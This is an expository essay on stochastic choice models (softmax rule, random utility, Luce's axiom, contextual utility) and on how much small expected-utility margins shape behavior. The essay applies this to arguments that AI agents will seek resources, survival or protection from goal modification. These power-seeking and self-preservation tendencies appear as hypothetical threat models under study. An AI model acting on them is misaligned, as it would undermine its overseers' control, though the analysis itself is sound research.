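# Stochastic choice models and the behavioral weight of small expected-utility differences

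## Instrumental advantages and noisy choice

Stochastic choice models are mathematical accounts of decision-making in which a chooser picks better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. Psychologists built the first ones to explain why a person comparing two nearly equal lights sometimes calls one brighter and sometimes the other. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers later applied the models to many other kinds of choices. In the textbook model of rational choice, by contrast, an agent always takes the better option, however small its advantage.

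When one option is far better than the other, deterministic and stochastic choice models predict nearly the same behavior. Their predictions differ more when the options are close in expected utility, and many arguments about artificial intelligence concern differences that may be small. Many goals give an agent some reason to gather resources, keep its options open or avoid interruption. If the agent chooses noisily, the strength of that reason affects how likely it is to do these things.

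### Having a reason and acting on it

The standard measure of how good an option is for an agent is its expected utility. A utility is a number that expresses how much the agent values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles as the agent does. Whether a rational agent must meet those conditions is disputed, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it need not. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximize expected utility, while granting that this is a substantive assumption. It concerns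 how an agent pursues its ends and leaves open what those ends are.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps to achieve that objective, and as convergently instrumental when it helps to achieve a range of objectives. Some means help with so many objectives that one can recommend them without knowing which objective someone has. Tarsney's examples include survival, information, and all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds persuading other agents to do what one wants and preventing them from modifying one's goals. Both works repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for survival, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

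The best-known statement of this idea is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's sentence combines two separate claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his view, an argument that AI systems will disempower humanity must also show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

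The margin, written Δ, measures the balance of an agent's reasons between two options. It is the expected utility of one option minus that of the other, counting all of the agent's goals. A margin is instrumental if it exists because an option helps to achieve further goals, not because the agent values the option for itself. The money raises Thorstad's margin for robbing the bank, but his scruples bring it well below zero. An agent can therefore have some reason to do X even when the margin for X is negative.

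An agent may also fail to act on a reason that nothing outweighs. Suppose an agent has counted everything it cares about and X still has a slightly higher expected utility than the alternatives. Whether the agent does X depends on how closely its choices follow its expected utilities, and Thorstad's example does not address this.

### The spare server

Suppose an AI agent has one job, such as converting a large archive of documents to a new format. It can start at once and finish with probability 0.900, or first reserve a spare server, which takes over if the main machine fails, and finish with probability 0.905. The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It cares about nothing else, so the time the reservation takes doesn't matter to it.

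Starting at once has an expected utility of 0.900 × 1 + 0.100 × 0 = 0.900. The same calculation gives 0.905 for reserving first, so Δ = 0.005. Over a thousand such jobs, an agent that always reserved first would finish about 905, compared with about 900 for an agent that never did.

This margin is purely instrumental, since the spare server would be worth nothing to the agent without the job. There would also be some positive margin if the job were rendering a film or searching for a new alloy, as long as a machine failure could ruin that job too. The example is deliberately harmless, because reserving a backup is ordinary engineering prudence. More worrying cases have the same structure, in which a means serves most goals but, on a given occasion, serves them only a little.

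A perfect maximizer reserves every time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, use the phrase "perfect maximizers" for the players of standard game theory, who always act to get the highest expected payoff. Such an agent is indifferent when the margin is exactly zero, but it is certain to reserve at any margin above zero, however small. It would reserve just as reliably if the spare server raised the probability of success from 0.900 to 0.900001.

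The size of an advantage does limit the risk the maximizer will take to get it. If sending the reservation request has some probability *p* of crashing the job for good, reserving succeeds with probability 0.905 × (1 − *p*), which stays above 0.900 only while *p* is less than about 0.0055. Tarsney makes the general point that an agent that would gain from a more powerful position will take a small enough risk to reach it. The maximizer is thus quite insensitive to the size of an advantage unless the advantage comes with a drawback. Arguments that go from "useful for almost any goal" to "almost any agent will do it" rely on this insensitivity, as do formal results on power-seeking that assume perfect maximization.

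### Choosers who change their answers

People do not behave like perfect maximizers, at least when the options are close. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, each four times, in random order and never twice in a row. All but three students changed their answer on at least one pair, and half did so on six or more. Still, in 81% of cases a student gave the same answer all four times. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that people reverse a substantial share of their choices whether days or minutes separate the trials, so slow changes of taste cannot be the whole explanation.

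Researchers still dispute the explanation. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, list three candidates: people's preferences fluctuate, people make mistakes, or people sometimes want to randomize. Their evidence for a wish to randomize includes a 2017 experiment in which they told participants that the same question would come several times in a row. Even so, 71% changed their answer at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva also reported that the difference in expected utility between two lotteries did little to predict which questions drew inconsistent answers. If that held generally, the size of the difference would be a poor guide to behavior, which would count against models that tie the probability of a choice to it.

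Alós-Ferrer and colleagues re-examined the 2017 data and found a flaw in the design. The questions were mainly either "easy", with lotteries that differed in expected value by $15 to $60, or "hard", with a difference of at most $7.25, and no pair lay in between. The labels therefore carried nearly all the information about utility differences, so the differences explained nothing further in a regression that included the labels. The Zurich experiment added intermediate pairs, and students contradicted themselves more often as the expected utilities drew closer. A further experiment let participants toss a coin for free instead of deciding, and halved all the prizes for some pairs, which reduced the differences in expected utility. Participants chose the coin toss more often for those pairs.

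This seems to establish that inconsistency rises as the margin between options shrinks, and that the 2017 result to the contrary came from the choice of questions. It does not rule out deliberate randomization, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that some people randomize on purpose. But when the coin toss cost money, their participants chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never chose it. The mixtures that the Zurich students picked openly also did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. Error near the point of indifference looks like the better explanation for inconsistency in ordinary repeated choices.

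Language models' choices vary too, in a somewhat different way. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a model's choice as a probability distribution over the alternatives, and the software that runs the model commonly draws an answer from that distribution at random. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about healthcare decisions, ten times for each version of a case. For the median configuration, the most common answer made up between 63% and 84% of the replies, depending on the question; random picking would have given 20% or 14%, depending on the answer scale. On multiple-choice examination questions, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small open models answered consistently only about 50% to 80% of the time. Neither study estimated utilities, so their results show that answers vary but not how large a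 utility difference would be needed to make them consistent.

### Choice probability and effective noise

A choice probability is the chance that an agent takes a particular option from a given set. One can estimate it by asking the same agent the same question many times. Economists often estimate it from a population instead, and *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that such data mix differences between people with variation within each person. Only the variation within one agent matters for the spare server. If 60% of agents always reserve it and 40% never do, none of them is choosing noisily.

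Effective noise is everything that keeps an agent's choices from following its expected utilities. It includes a misjudged failure rate for the main machine, an arithmetic slip, and a random draw at the moment of output. Some of this noise is more orderly than pure chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, the model picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored picking the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking produces that pattern, and asking each question repeatedly would not average it away.

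Three questions about the spare server are easy to confuse:

- Is the margin positive? This depends on the agent's goals and on the facts about servers, and it is what Thorstad, Tarsney and others mostly debate when they ask whether power is useful for most ends.
- How large is the margin relative to the noise? If the agent's judgments of the two options wander by a tenth of a unit of utility from one occasion to the next, an advantage of 0.005 will barely move its choices away from an even split. If they wander by a twentieth of a percent of a unit, the agent will reserve nearly every time.
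- Does the noise fall as ability grows? A more capable agent might estimate failure rates better and so waver less. It might also go on drawing its answers at random, or face harder decisions in which its estimates are as rough as before.

The discussion below assumes a positive margin and examines its size relative to the noise, then how noise relates to ability. The second question matters because, if noise shrinks as ability grows, an instrumental advantage too small to show in the behavior of one generation of agents could determine the behavior of the next, even if both generations want the same things.

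### From psychophysics to machine learning

The study of noisy choice began with perception. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, so people sometimes misrank two stimuli that are close. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choice frequencies in which each option's share depends on its strength relative to the total. Both worked in a tradition of experiments, recounted by Goeree and colleagues, in which people judged pairs of lights or sounds and answered erratically when the intensities were close. The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical method for predicting choices such as how people travel to work. In Access Magazine in 2002, he recalled forecasting that the San Francisco area's new BART railway would carry 6.3% of work trips, when the official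 forecast was about 15%. The actual figure was 6.2%, though he conceded that some of the assumptions behind his forecast had been wrong. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought noisy choice into game theory, with each player allowing for the noise in the others' choices. Machine-learning researchers use the same family of models to infer what people want from what they choose, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that one of these models was used in training ChatGPT on human feedback. The most common version in that field is called Boltzmann rationality, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and its formula, the softmax rule, gives an exact weight to a utility difference of any size.

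## The softmax rule and the weight it gives a small difference

Under the softmax rule, an agent that faces options with expected utilities U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(βUᵢ) / [exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂) + … + exp(βUₙ)].

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The inverse temperature β, which is zero or greater, measures how closely the agent's choices follow its expected utilities. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the agent picks uniformly at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best option approaches 1.

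With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βU₁) leaves

P(1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βΔ)],

where Δ = U₁ − U₂ is the margin. The odds are simpler still. In P(1)/P(2) the sums cancel, which leaves exp(βΔ), so the natural logarithm of the odds is exactly βΔ. The sums also cancel for any pair within a larger set, so the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a convenient property that causes trouble when some options are near-copies of others.

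Reserving the spare server raised the probability of finishing the job from 0.900 to 0.905, so Δ = 0.005. The table gives the agent's behavior at four values of β, and the last column gives the number of independent choices an observer would need to tell the agent from a fair coin.

| β | βΔ | Odds of reserving | Probability of reserving | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.50125 | about 1.25 million |
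| 10 | 0.05 | 1.051 | 0.5125 | about 12,500 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.622 | about 130 |
| 1000 | 5 | 148 | 0.993 | 6 |

These values of β apply only when success is worth 1 and failure 0. If success were worth 100, a β one hundredth as large would produce the same behavior.

### No threshold, and no certainty

Since exp(βΔ) exceeds 1 whenever β and Δ are positive, any advantage makes the agent more likely than not to reserve. The perfect maximizer's probability of reserving jumps from 0 to 1 as Δ crosses zero, whereas the softmax agent's rises gradually. Near a tie, the softmax probability is about one half plus βΔ/4, because the slope of the curve is βP(1 − P), which equals β/4 when P is one half. At β = 10, the spare server's advantage therefore adds about 0.0125 to the probability, and half the advantage would add half as much.

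Choosing the better option 95% of the time requires a much larger difference in expected utility. A 95% choice rate means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so Δ must be about 2.94/β. At β = 10 that is 0.294, about 59 times the spare server's advantage of 0.005. An agent would need a β of about 589 to reserve the server 95% of the time for that advantage.

The curve is steepest at a tie, so a small instrumental advantage changes the probability most when the agent's other goals leave the options nearly balanced, and less when they strongly favor one option. Suppose the server belongs to another team, and the agent counts taking it as a loss of 0.055 in utility. The margin is now −0.050, and at β = 100 the agent reserves with probability 0.0067. If the server were useless for the job, the margin would be −0.055 and the probability 0.0041. The advantage still multiplies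 the odds by 1.65, but it adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the probability, compared with twelve points near a tie.

Small differences in expected utility are also the last to show in behavior as β rises. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves that an inferior option's probability can rise at first. It rises as long as the option's value exceeds the average value of all the options, weighted by their current probabilities, and then falls. If the example also includes a hasty method that finishes the job with probability 0.5, the agent starts at once, without the spare server, with probability 0.333 at β = 0, 0.483 at β = 10, 0.378 at β = 100 and 0.007 at β = 1000. The agent first largely stops choosing the hasty method, and strongly favors the better of the other two options only at much higher β.

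An observer could easily miss the agent's preference at β = 10. By the usual formula, detecting it 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level takes 7.85 × 0.25 / (P − 0.5)² choices, or roughly 12,500 for P = 0.5125. Halving P − 0.5 quadruples that number. A trial with 500 choices would detect the preference only about 9% of the time, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate for a fair coin, so a null result would be very little evidence about whether the agent has the preference. At β = 1000, six choices are enough, because the agent reserves all six times with probability 0.96, while a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only 3% of the time.

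### Disturbances added to each option

Researchers have derived the softmax formula from quite different starting points, and the derivations disagree about what the noise is.

In a random utility model, the agent adds a random disturbance to every option's expected utility on each occasion and takes the option with the highest total. Goeree and colleagues write the total as U + ε/β, so a larger β shrinks the disturbances. To produce the softmax rule, the disturbances must be independent and ε must follow the Gumbel (double exponential) distribution, in which ε is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The standard deviation of ε is about 1.28, so at β = 10 the disturbances have a standard deviation of about 0.128, which is much larger than a margin of 0.005.

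Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that he credits to Holman and Marley:

1. The agent picks option i when βUᵢ + εᵢ is larger than the same sum for every other option.
2. Write vᵢ for exp(βUᵢ) and Yᵢ for exp(−εᵢ). The exponential of the sum is vᵢ/Yᵢ, so the agent picks the option with the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ.
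3. If εᵢ is Gumbel, then Yᵢ exceeds any positive number y with probability exp(−y). Waiting times for an event with a constant rate of 1 have this distribution, and Yᵢ/vᵢ is the waiting time for an event with rate vᵢ.
4. The choice is therefore a race between alarm clocks, each of which may ring at any moment, at its own rate. The probability that clock i rings first is its share of the total rate, vᵢ divided by the sum of all the v's. That is the softmax rule.

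McFadden published this result in 1974, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) restates it, using the name Weibull for the distribution. McFadden and Yellott also independently proved that no other distribution gives the same choice probabilities. The proof requires choices among three or more options. For choices between only two, other distributions can give exactly the same probabilities, though the known example is contrived and has a page-long formula.

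The disturbances may stand for Thurstone's varying impressions. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) add that they may also stand for differences between people in risk aversion, envy or altruism that a researcher cannot see. If the disturbances reflect such unseen differences, the chooser may be making no mistakes. A commuter who drives when the model assigns the train higher utility may have heavy luggage, and an agent that passes up the spare server may know of a queue for it, in which case neither choice counts as effective noise.

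The disturbances must also affect the options alike. In an example from the same paper, the options have utilities of 1 and 2, and only the worse one receives a disturbance. The disturbance is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero, yet the agent takes the worse option 90% of the time. The guarantee that a positive margin makes an option more likely thus depends on an assumption about the noise, which an agent with lopsided evaluation errors can violate.

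### Luce's axiom and the exponential

Luce's derivation assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. It assumes no process inside the agent. It follows that each option i has a positive strength vᵢ, and that the probability of choosing it, P(i), is vᵢ divided by the sum of the strengths of the available options. This is because one option can be given a strength of 1 and every other option a strength equal to its odds against that one, and the assumption guarantees that these odds hold in every set.

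The axiom does not determine how strength depends on expected utility. Goeree and colleagues point out that the simplest option, setting strength equal to utility, does not work for negative utilities, and that adding a constant to every utility changes the probabilities. A utility scale has no natural zero, so adding a constant should not matter, but raising both utilities by 10 units would lower the spare server's probability from 0.5014 to 0.5001.

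Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, therefore uses a stronger condition, in which the odds depend only on the difference in expected utility. Call the odds ψ(d) for a difference d. Suppose a beats b by d₁, and b beats c by d₂. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation. If a difference of 0.1 makes the odds 2 to 1, then 0.2 must make them 4 to 1, 0.3 must make them 8 to 1, and 0.05 must make them 1.41 to 1. The same reasoning fixes the odds for every fractional multiple of 0.1. If the odds always rise with the difference, these values also fix the odds for every difference in between, so ψ(d) must be exp(βd) for some positive β, which gives the softmax rule.

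The equation also rules out a threshold below which an agent ignores differences. Suppose an agent ignored differences of 0.005, so that ψ(0.005) = 1. A difference of 1 is two hundred such steps, so ψ(1) = 1²⁰⁰ = 1, and the agent would be indifferent between certain success and certain failure. An agent that ignores small advantages but responds to large ones must therefore violate the condition somewhere, and real agents may well do so.

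The argument requires at least three options. With only two, any increasing function of the difference meets the condition if it treats the options symmetrically, and so gives each a probability of one half at a tie. An agent that only ever chose between reserving and not reserving could therefore follow a different curve, such as the one that normally distributed noise produces. The derivation constrains choice frequencies without assuming anything about the noise behind them.

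### Expected utility plus entropy

An agent can also reach the softmax rule by choosing its own probabilities. Suppose it sets P(1), …, P(n) to maximize

Σ P(i)Uᵢ + H/β, where H = −Σ P(i) ln P(i).

H is the entropy of the choice, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one option and 0.693 when two options are equally likely. The temperature T = 1/β sets how much expected utility a unit of entropy is worth.

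Let P be the probability of choosing the better of two options. Raising P increases expected utility at the rate Δ and reduces entropy, which has weight 1/β, at the rate ln[P/(1 − P)]. At the best P, Δ equals ln[P/(1 − P)]/β, so the log-odds equal βΔ. With more options, the same condition must hold between every pair, which gives the general formula.

At β = 10, always reserving the server scores 0.90500 and a coin toss scores 0.90250 + 0.06931 = 0.97181. The best mixture, with P = 0.5125, scores 0.97185. The agent spreads its choices almost evenly because the 0.06931 gained from an even split far exceeds the 0.00250 of expected utility lost. At β = 1000, always reserving scores 0.9050 and the coin toss only 0.9032, so the best mixture is close to always reserving.

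This calculation also explains why the softmax rule has no threshold below which a difference is ignored. Near an even split, shifting a little probability toward the better option barely reduces entropy, so even a tiny advantage justifies some shift. Near certainty, the entropy lost per unit of probability shifted grows without limit, so the agent never chooses the better option with certainty.

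In this derivation, the agent or its designer deliberately gives up some expected utility in exchange for randomness. Designers of learning systems often add an entropy term so that a program keeps trying alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two other interpretations. The formula may describe the least committal guess an observer can make from only certain facts about the agent's behavior, or it may reflect the effort of finding out which option is best.

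Pitis lists ten earlier derivations and motivations for the softmax form, from economics, information theory and machine learning, and takes their convergence as evidence that the form is important. That seems right mathematically, but the convergence is weaker evidence about agents, because many of the derivations assume the independence condition or another condition with the same effect. The choice of Gumbel disturbances or entropy also matters, since normal disturbances or another measure of spread would lead to a different rule.

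### A norm for agents

Pitis uses axioms similar to those Luce used to describe how people choose, but uses them to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose. Pitis has to overcome a conflict with expected utility theory, because an agent that values its own mixture of options at expected utility plus an entropy bonus violates that theory whenever it randomizes.

The proposed solution separates chance from choice. The environment settles a matter of chance, such as whether the main machine fails. The agent settles a matter of choice, such as whether to reserve the server. Expected utility theory then governs only base prospects, which are situations paired with a fixed plan, so that all the randomness comes from the environment. The axioms are as follows:

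- **Expected utility.** The agent's preferences among lotteries over base prospects meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks two plans that begin with the same action just as it ranks what follows that action.
- **Independence for choices.** The odds between two options depend only on the difference in their expected utilities.
- **Independence for values.** The probability of picking an option depends only on how much value the set of options would lose without it.
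- **Monotonicity for choices.** A better option always has a strictly higher probability.
- **Monotonicity for values.** Improving an option never lowers the value of the set.

Pitis proves that an agent with three or more actions satisfies all of these exactly when it follows the softmax rule for some positive β and values a set of options at its expected utility plus H/β. The proof also assumes that the agent averages over chance in the usual way when further choices lie ahead.

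The choice probabilities follow from Cauchy's equation. For the values, let f(p) be the value a set loses when an option with choice probability p is removed. The total value of a three-option set must be the same whatever order the options are added in, and only f(p) = −ln(1 − p)/β satisfies this and agrees with the softmax odds. In the spare server example at β = 10, the two options together are worth 0.9718 and the option without the server is worth 0.900 alone, so removing the server option loses 0.0718. The formula gives the same loss, −ln(0.4875)/10 = 0.0718. Most of this loss is the value that the axioms assign to having a choice, since the server itself adds only 0.005.

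The independence condition for choices is useful in practice because a designer can add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the rest. But sensible procedures violate it. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent draws a plausible value for each option from its beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. In an example from Pitis, option a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and option b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Between the two, the agent picks a three times as often as b. If we add option c, which is worth exactly 3, the agent picks a only twice as often as b. This doesn't seem irrational, because c wins only when both draws are low, and in those cases a would have beaten b. So it isn't clear that an agent whose noise comes from uncertainty about its options should obey the condition.

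Pitis introduced independence for values and calls it a strong assumption on which much of the argument depends. The argument for it is that removing either of two options with equal choice probability changes the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so the two losses should be equal. But the removals can affect the agent's success differently. At β = 10, suppose one set holds two ways of doing a job that each succeed with probability 0.900, and another holds three ways that succeed with probabilities 0.969, 0.900 and 0.900. The agent picks the first option in either set half the time. Removing it from the first set leaves the success rate at 0.900, whereas removing it from the second lowers the average success rate from about 0.935 to 0.900. The axiom requires the agent to treat these losses as equal, which is hard to justify if only success matters.

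Monotonicity for choices requires that a better option always get a strictly higher probability, and it is the axiom that excludes the perfect maximizer. With three unequal options, a maximizer gives both inferior ones a probability of zero, although one is better than the other. The axioms therefore determine the form that randomness takes in an agent that meets this requirement, but they give no reason to randomize.

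The axioms also leave β open, and Pitis proves that the agent's actual return, excluding the entropy bonus, never falls as β rises. At β = 10 the spare-server agent falls short of the maximizer by an average of 0.0024 per job, and at β = 1000 by 0.00003. A designer who cares only about results would choose the highest β available, which the axioms permit. Pitis concedes that the theorem replaces the question "why softmax?" with "why accept the two independence conditions?", and that it assumes that choosing has value.

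### Whether a randomizing agent can maximize expected utility

On the ordinary definition, a rational agent can choose randomly only between tied options. If an agent reserves the server with probability P, its expected utility is 0.900 + 0.005P, which is highest at P = 1. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) call it well known in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* that rational agents choose deterministically except when options are tied, and note that researchers therefore describe softmax agents as "approximately optimal".

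Tolpin and Dobkin object to that description. In their example, Alice goes to one bar 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. A softmax model with β = 1 would explain this with a utility difference of about 0.2 and treat every visit to the second bar as a small mistake. But Alice could always go to the first bar if she wanted to. She sometimes likes a crowd and sometimes prefers to read in peace, so they conclude that she prefers the mixture itself.

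This is a fair warning against inferring utilities from frequencies and then blaming the agent for not maximizing them, but it doesn't show that randomizing is optimal. If Alice's mood varies, she may be taking the better option every evening. If she values variety, alternating regularly would suit her as well as choosing at random. Neither explanation applies to the spare-server agent, which cares only about finishing the job.

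The distinction between chance and choice allows a different defense. Suppose an outside device reserves the server with probability 0.5125, the same probability as the softmax agent at β = 10. The outcome probabilities are identical, but the device is worth 0.9026 to the agent, while by Pitis's axioms making the choice for itself is worth 0.9718. The agent's preferences about chance are still those of an expected-utility maximizer, and the difference of 0.0693 is a premium for being the one who chooses. The reason offered for the premium is that an agent in control can change course when it learns something. That makes sense for an agent that is still learning, but in a single choice with no information to come, a premium nearly fourteen times the margin looks arbitrary. The axioms show that a softmax agent can be coherent, but in such a case it is not maximizing expected utility in the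 usual sense.

Helzner takes a plainer view, using the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between commitment and performance. The agent is committed to maximizing expected utility, and β measures how well it acts on that commitment. The two interpretations fit the same choice frequencies but differ on whether the agent has a reason to change. If the randomness is a shortfall in performance, an agent that could easily raise its β would do better by its own standards if it did, so lower noise is useful for most goals. An agent that values the randomness for its own sake has no such reason to raise β.

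## When a utility difference counts as small

Whether an agent's β is high or low depends on the units of utility, and expected utility has no natural unit. An agent that values a finished job at 10 and a failed one at 0 has the same preferences as one that values them at 1 and 0.

If the first agent also has one tenth of the second's β, both choose with the same probabilities, so only the product βΔ affects behavior. Bland and Turocy prove the corresponding result for games in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (2024) and point out that β is measured in inverse units of utility. The temperature T is therefore measured in units of utility, like the margin, and the margin is small or large only relative to T.

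A numerically large β may therefore describe a fairly erratic chooser. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which users choose among companies that run language models, and they set β to 1000. But they measure value in dollars, and the value each company offers users is only a few thousandths of a dollar per query. When one company's offer is better than another's by a thousandth of a dollar, βΔ is 1, and users favor the better offer by odds of only 2.7 to 1.

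An observer can't tell from choices alone which of two agents has the higher β. Log-odds of 0.05 could come from a precise agent that cares little about the job or from an erratic one that cares a lot. To compare their β values, the observer has to decide which utility difference for the first agent equals a given difference for the second.

### Common scales

The simplest convention is to assign the worst outcome in a fixed set a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. On that scale, β is the log-odds that the agent picks the best outcome over the worst when it can have either for certain. If those outcomes are a job succeeding and a job failing, an agent with β = 10 picks success over failure with odds of about 22,000 to 1, while an agent with β = 1 picks failure 27% of the time. The scale depends on which outcomes are in the set. If the worst one is instead a fire in the data center,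 a failed job may have a utility of 0.99, and the same behavior then requires a β a hundred times as large.

Money is a more concrete measure, but people differ in how much an extra dollar matters to them. Economists often assume that m dollars have a utility of m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or ln m when ω = 1. Here ω measures risk aversion. When ω is zero, every dollar adds the same utility, and when it is higher, each further dollar adds less than the one before. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, fitted this formula with a noise term to 53 people who had each made 500 choices between lotteries. A person whose ω was higher by 0.5 typically had an estimated β about eight times as high. Much of that increase occurs because the formula produces smaller utility differences as ω rises and a larger β has to compensate, so it doesn't mean that the more cautious people were eight times as precise.

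Wilcox proposes a third yardstick, the range of outcomes in the choice at hand. In this model, called contextual utility, the log-odds of choosing the better of two options (in its logistic version) are

λΔ/R,

where R is the utility of the best outcome that either option could produce minus the utility of the worst. Multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies both Δ and R by ten, so λ is a pure number with no units. The model also makes a psychological claim, because R changes from one choice to the next and the noise changes with it. The idea comes from experiments of the 1950s in which people had to identify tones. They confused the same target tones more often when the experimenter mixed them into a wider range of other tones.

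Wilcox tested contextual utility on an experiment by Hey and Orme, in which 80 people chose between lotteries with prizes of £0 to £30. He fitted several noise models to the choices with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then used them to predict the choices with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test, because people took the safer lottery 76% of the time in the choices used for fitting and only 38% of the time in the choices to be predicted. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than ordinary logit noise and two other rivals. Replacing ordinary logit noise with contextual utility improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by up to 113 points, whereas replacing expected utility with a more flexible theory of preferences improved it by at most 21. However, contextual utility did not fit the original data convincingly better than ordinary logit noise, so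 the evidence for it comes from one prediction exercise.

### A catastrophe that both options share

Suppose starting the job at once and reserving the server first each carry a one-in-a-million chance of wiping the whole archive, and the agent gives this outcome a utility of −99. The risk is the same either way, so the margin is still almost exactly 0.005. With a fixed β of 10, the agent still reserves with probability 0.5125.

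Under contextual utility with λ = 10, increasing the range R from 1 to 100 reduces the log-odds from 0.05 to 0.0005 and the probability of reserving from 0.5125 to 0.500125. An observer would need about 126 million choices to detect the preference, compared with 12,500 before. The same utility difference has a larger effect when the range is smaller. If failure meant only a short delay, with a utility of 0.9, and the server raised the chance of success by five percentage points, Δ would again be 0.005 but R would be 0.1. The agent would then reserve with probability 0.622.

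The two models also make different predictions when the stakes rise. Suppose a finished job is worth 1000 instead of 1. The margin becomes 5, and an agent with a fixed β of 10 is practically certain to reserve. Under contextual utility, the range grows by the same factor, so the probability of reserving stays at 0.5125. The argument that even a slight instrumental advantage will govern behavior when enough is at stake therefore depends on the noise not growing with the stakes.

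Contextual utility is hard to believe literally, because the utility range R doesn't depend on how likely each possible outcome is. A one-in-a-million catastrophe widens the range just as much as a one-in-ten catastrophe, and the effect vanishes abruptly when the probability reaches zero. It seems more plausible that unlikely outcomes would affect an agent's noise less. The example lotteries that Wilcox discusses mostly have probabilities in eighths, and choices among such lotteries reveal little about how people respond to remote risks.

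### Risk aversion that works backward

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that fixing β while changing the utility function can produce odd results. In one of their examples, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. With the money formula above, the gamble has higher expected utility than the certain $5 when ω is below 0.19 and lower when ω is above 0.19. A more risk-averse person should therefore take the gamble less often. The table gives the probability of taking the gamble under the softmax rule with β = 1 and under contextual utility with λ = 5.

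| Risk aversion (ω) | Softmax, β = 1 | Contextual utility, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.540 |
| 0.75 | 0.220 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.011 |

Under the softmax rule, the probability falls until ω is about 0.75 and then climbs back toward one half. The climb comes from the formula, which at ω = 5 puts the utilities of $1 and $60 only 0.25 apart. With β = 1, a person who should be extremely cautious is instead nearly indifferent to money, and would take a certain $60 over a certain $1 just 56% of the time.

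Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens with every pair of gambles in which low risk aversion favors one and high risk aversion favors the other. It happens with both standard formulas and with any independent, identically distributed disturbances, not just those behind the softmax rule. Larger prizes make the problem worse by moving the turning point down toward the ω at which the two gambles tie, which is 0.19 in the example. With large enough prizes, a researcher who fits the model to such choices can never assign a person an ω much above 0.19, however cautious the person is. In choices by 253 people, the usual model gave an average ω of 0.66, while a model without the defect gave 0.75. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

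Contextual utility removes the reversal in the table because it divides the utility difference by the shrinking range. But this fix works only for simple gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester construct a pair of gambles with prizes of 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 for which, even under contextual utility, a person with ω = 0.9 takes the riskier one more often than a person with ω = 0.7.

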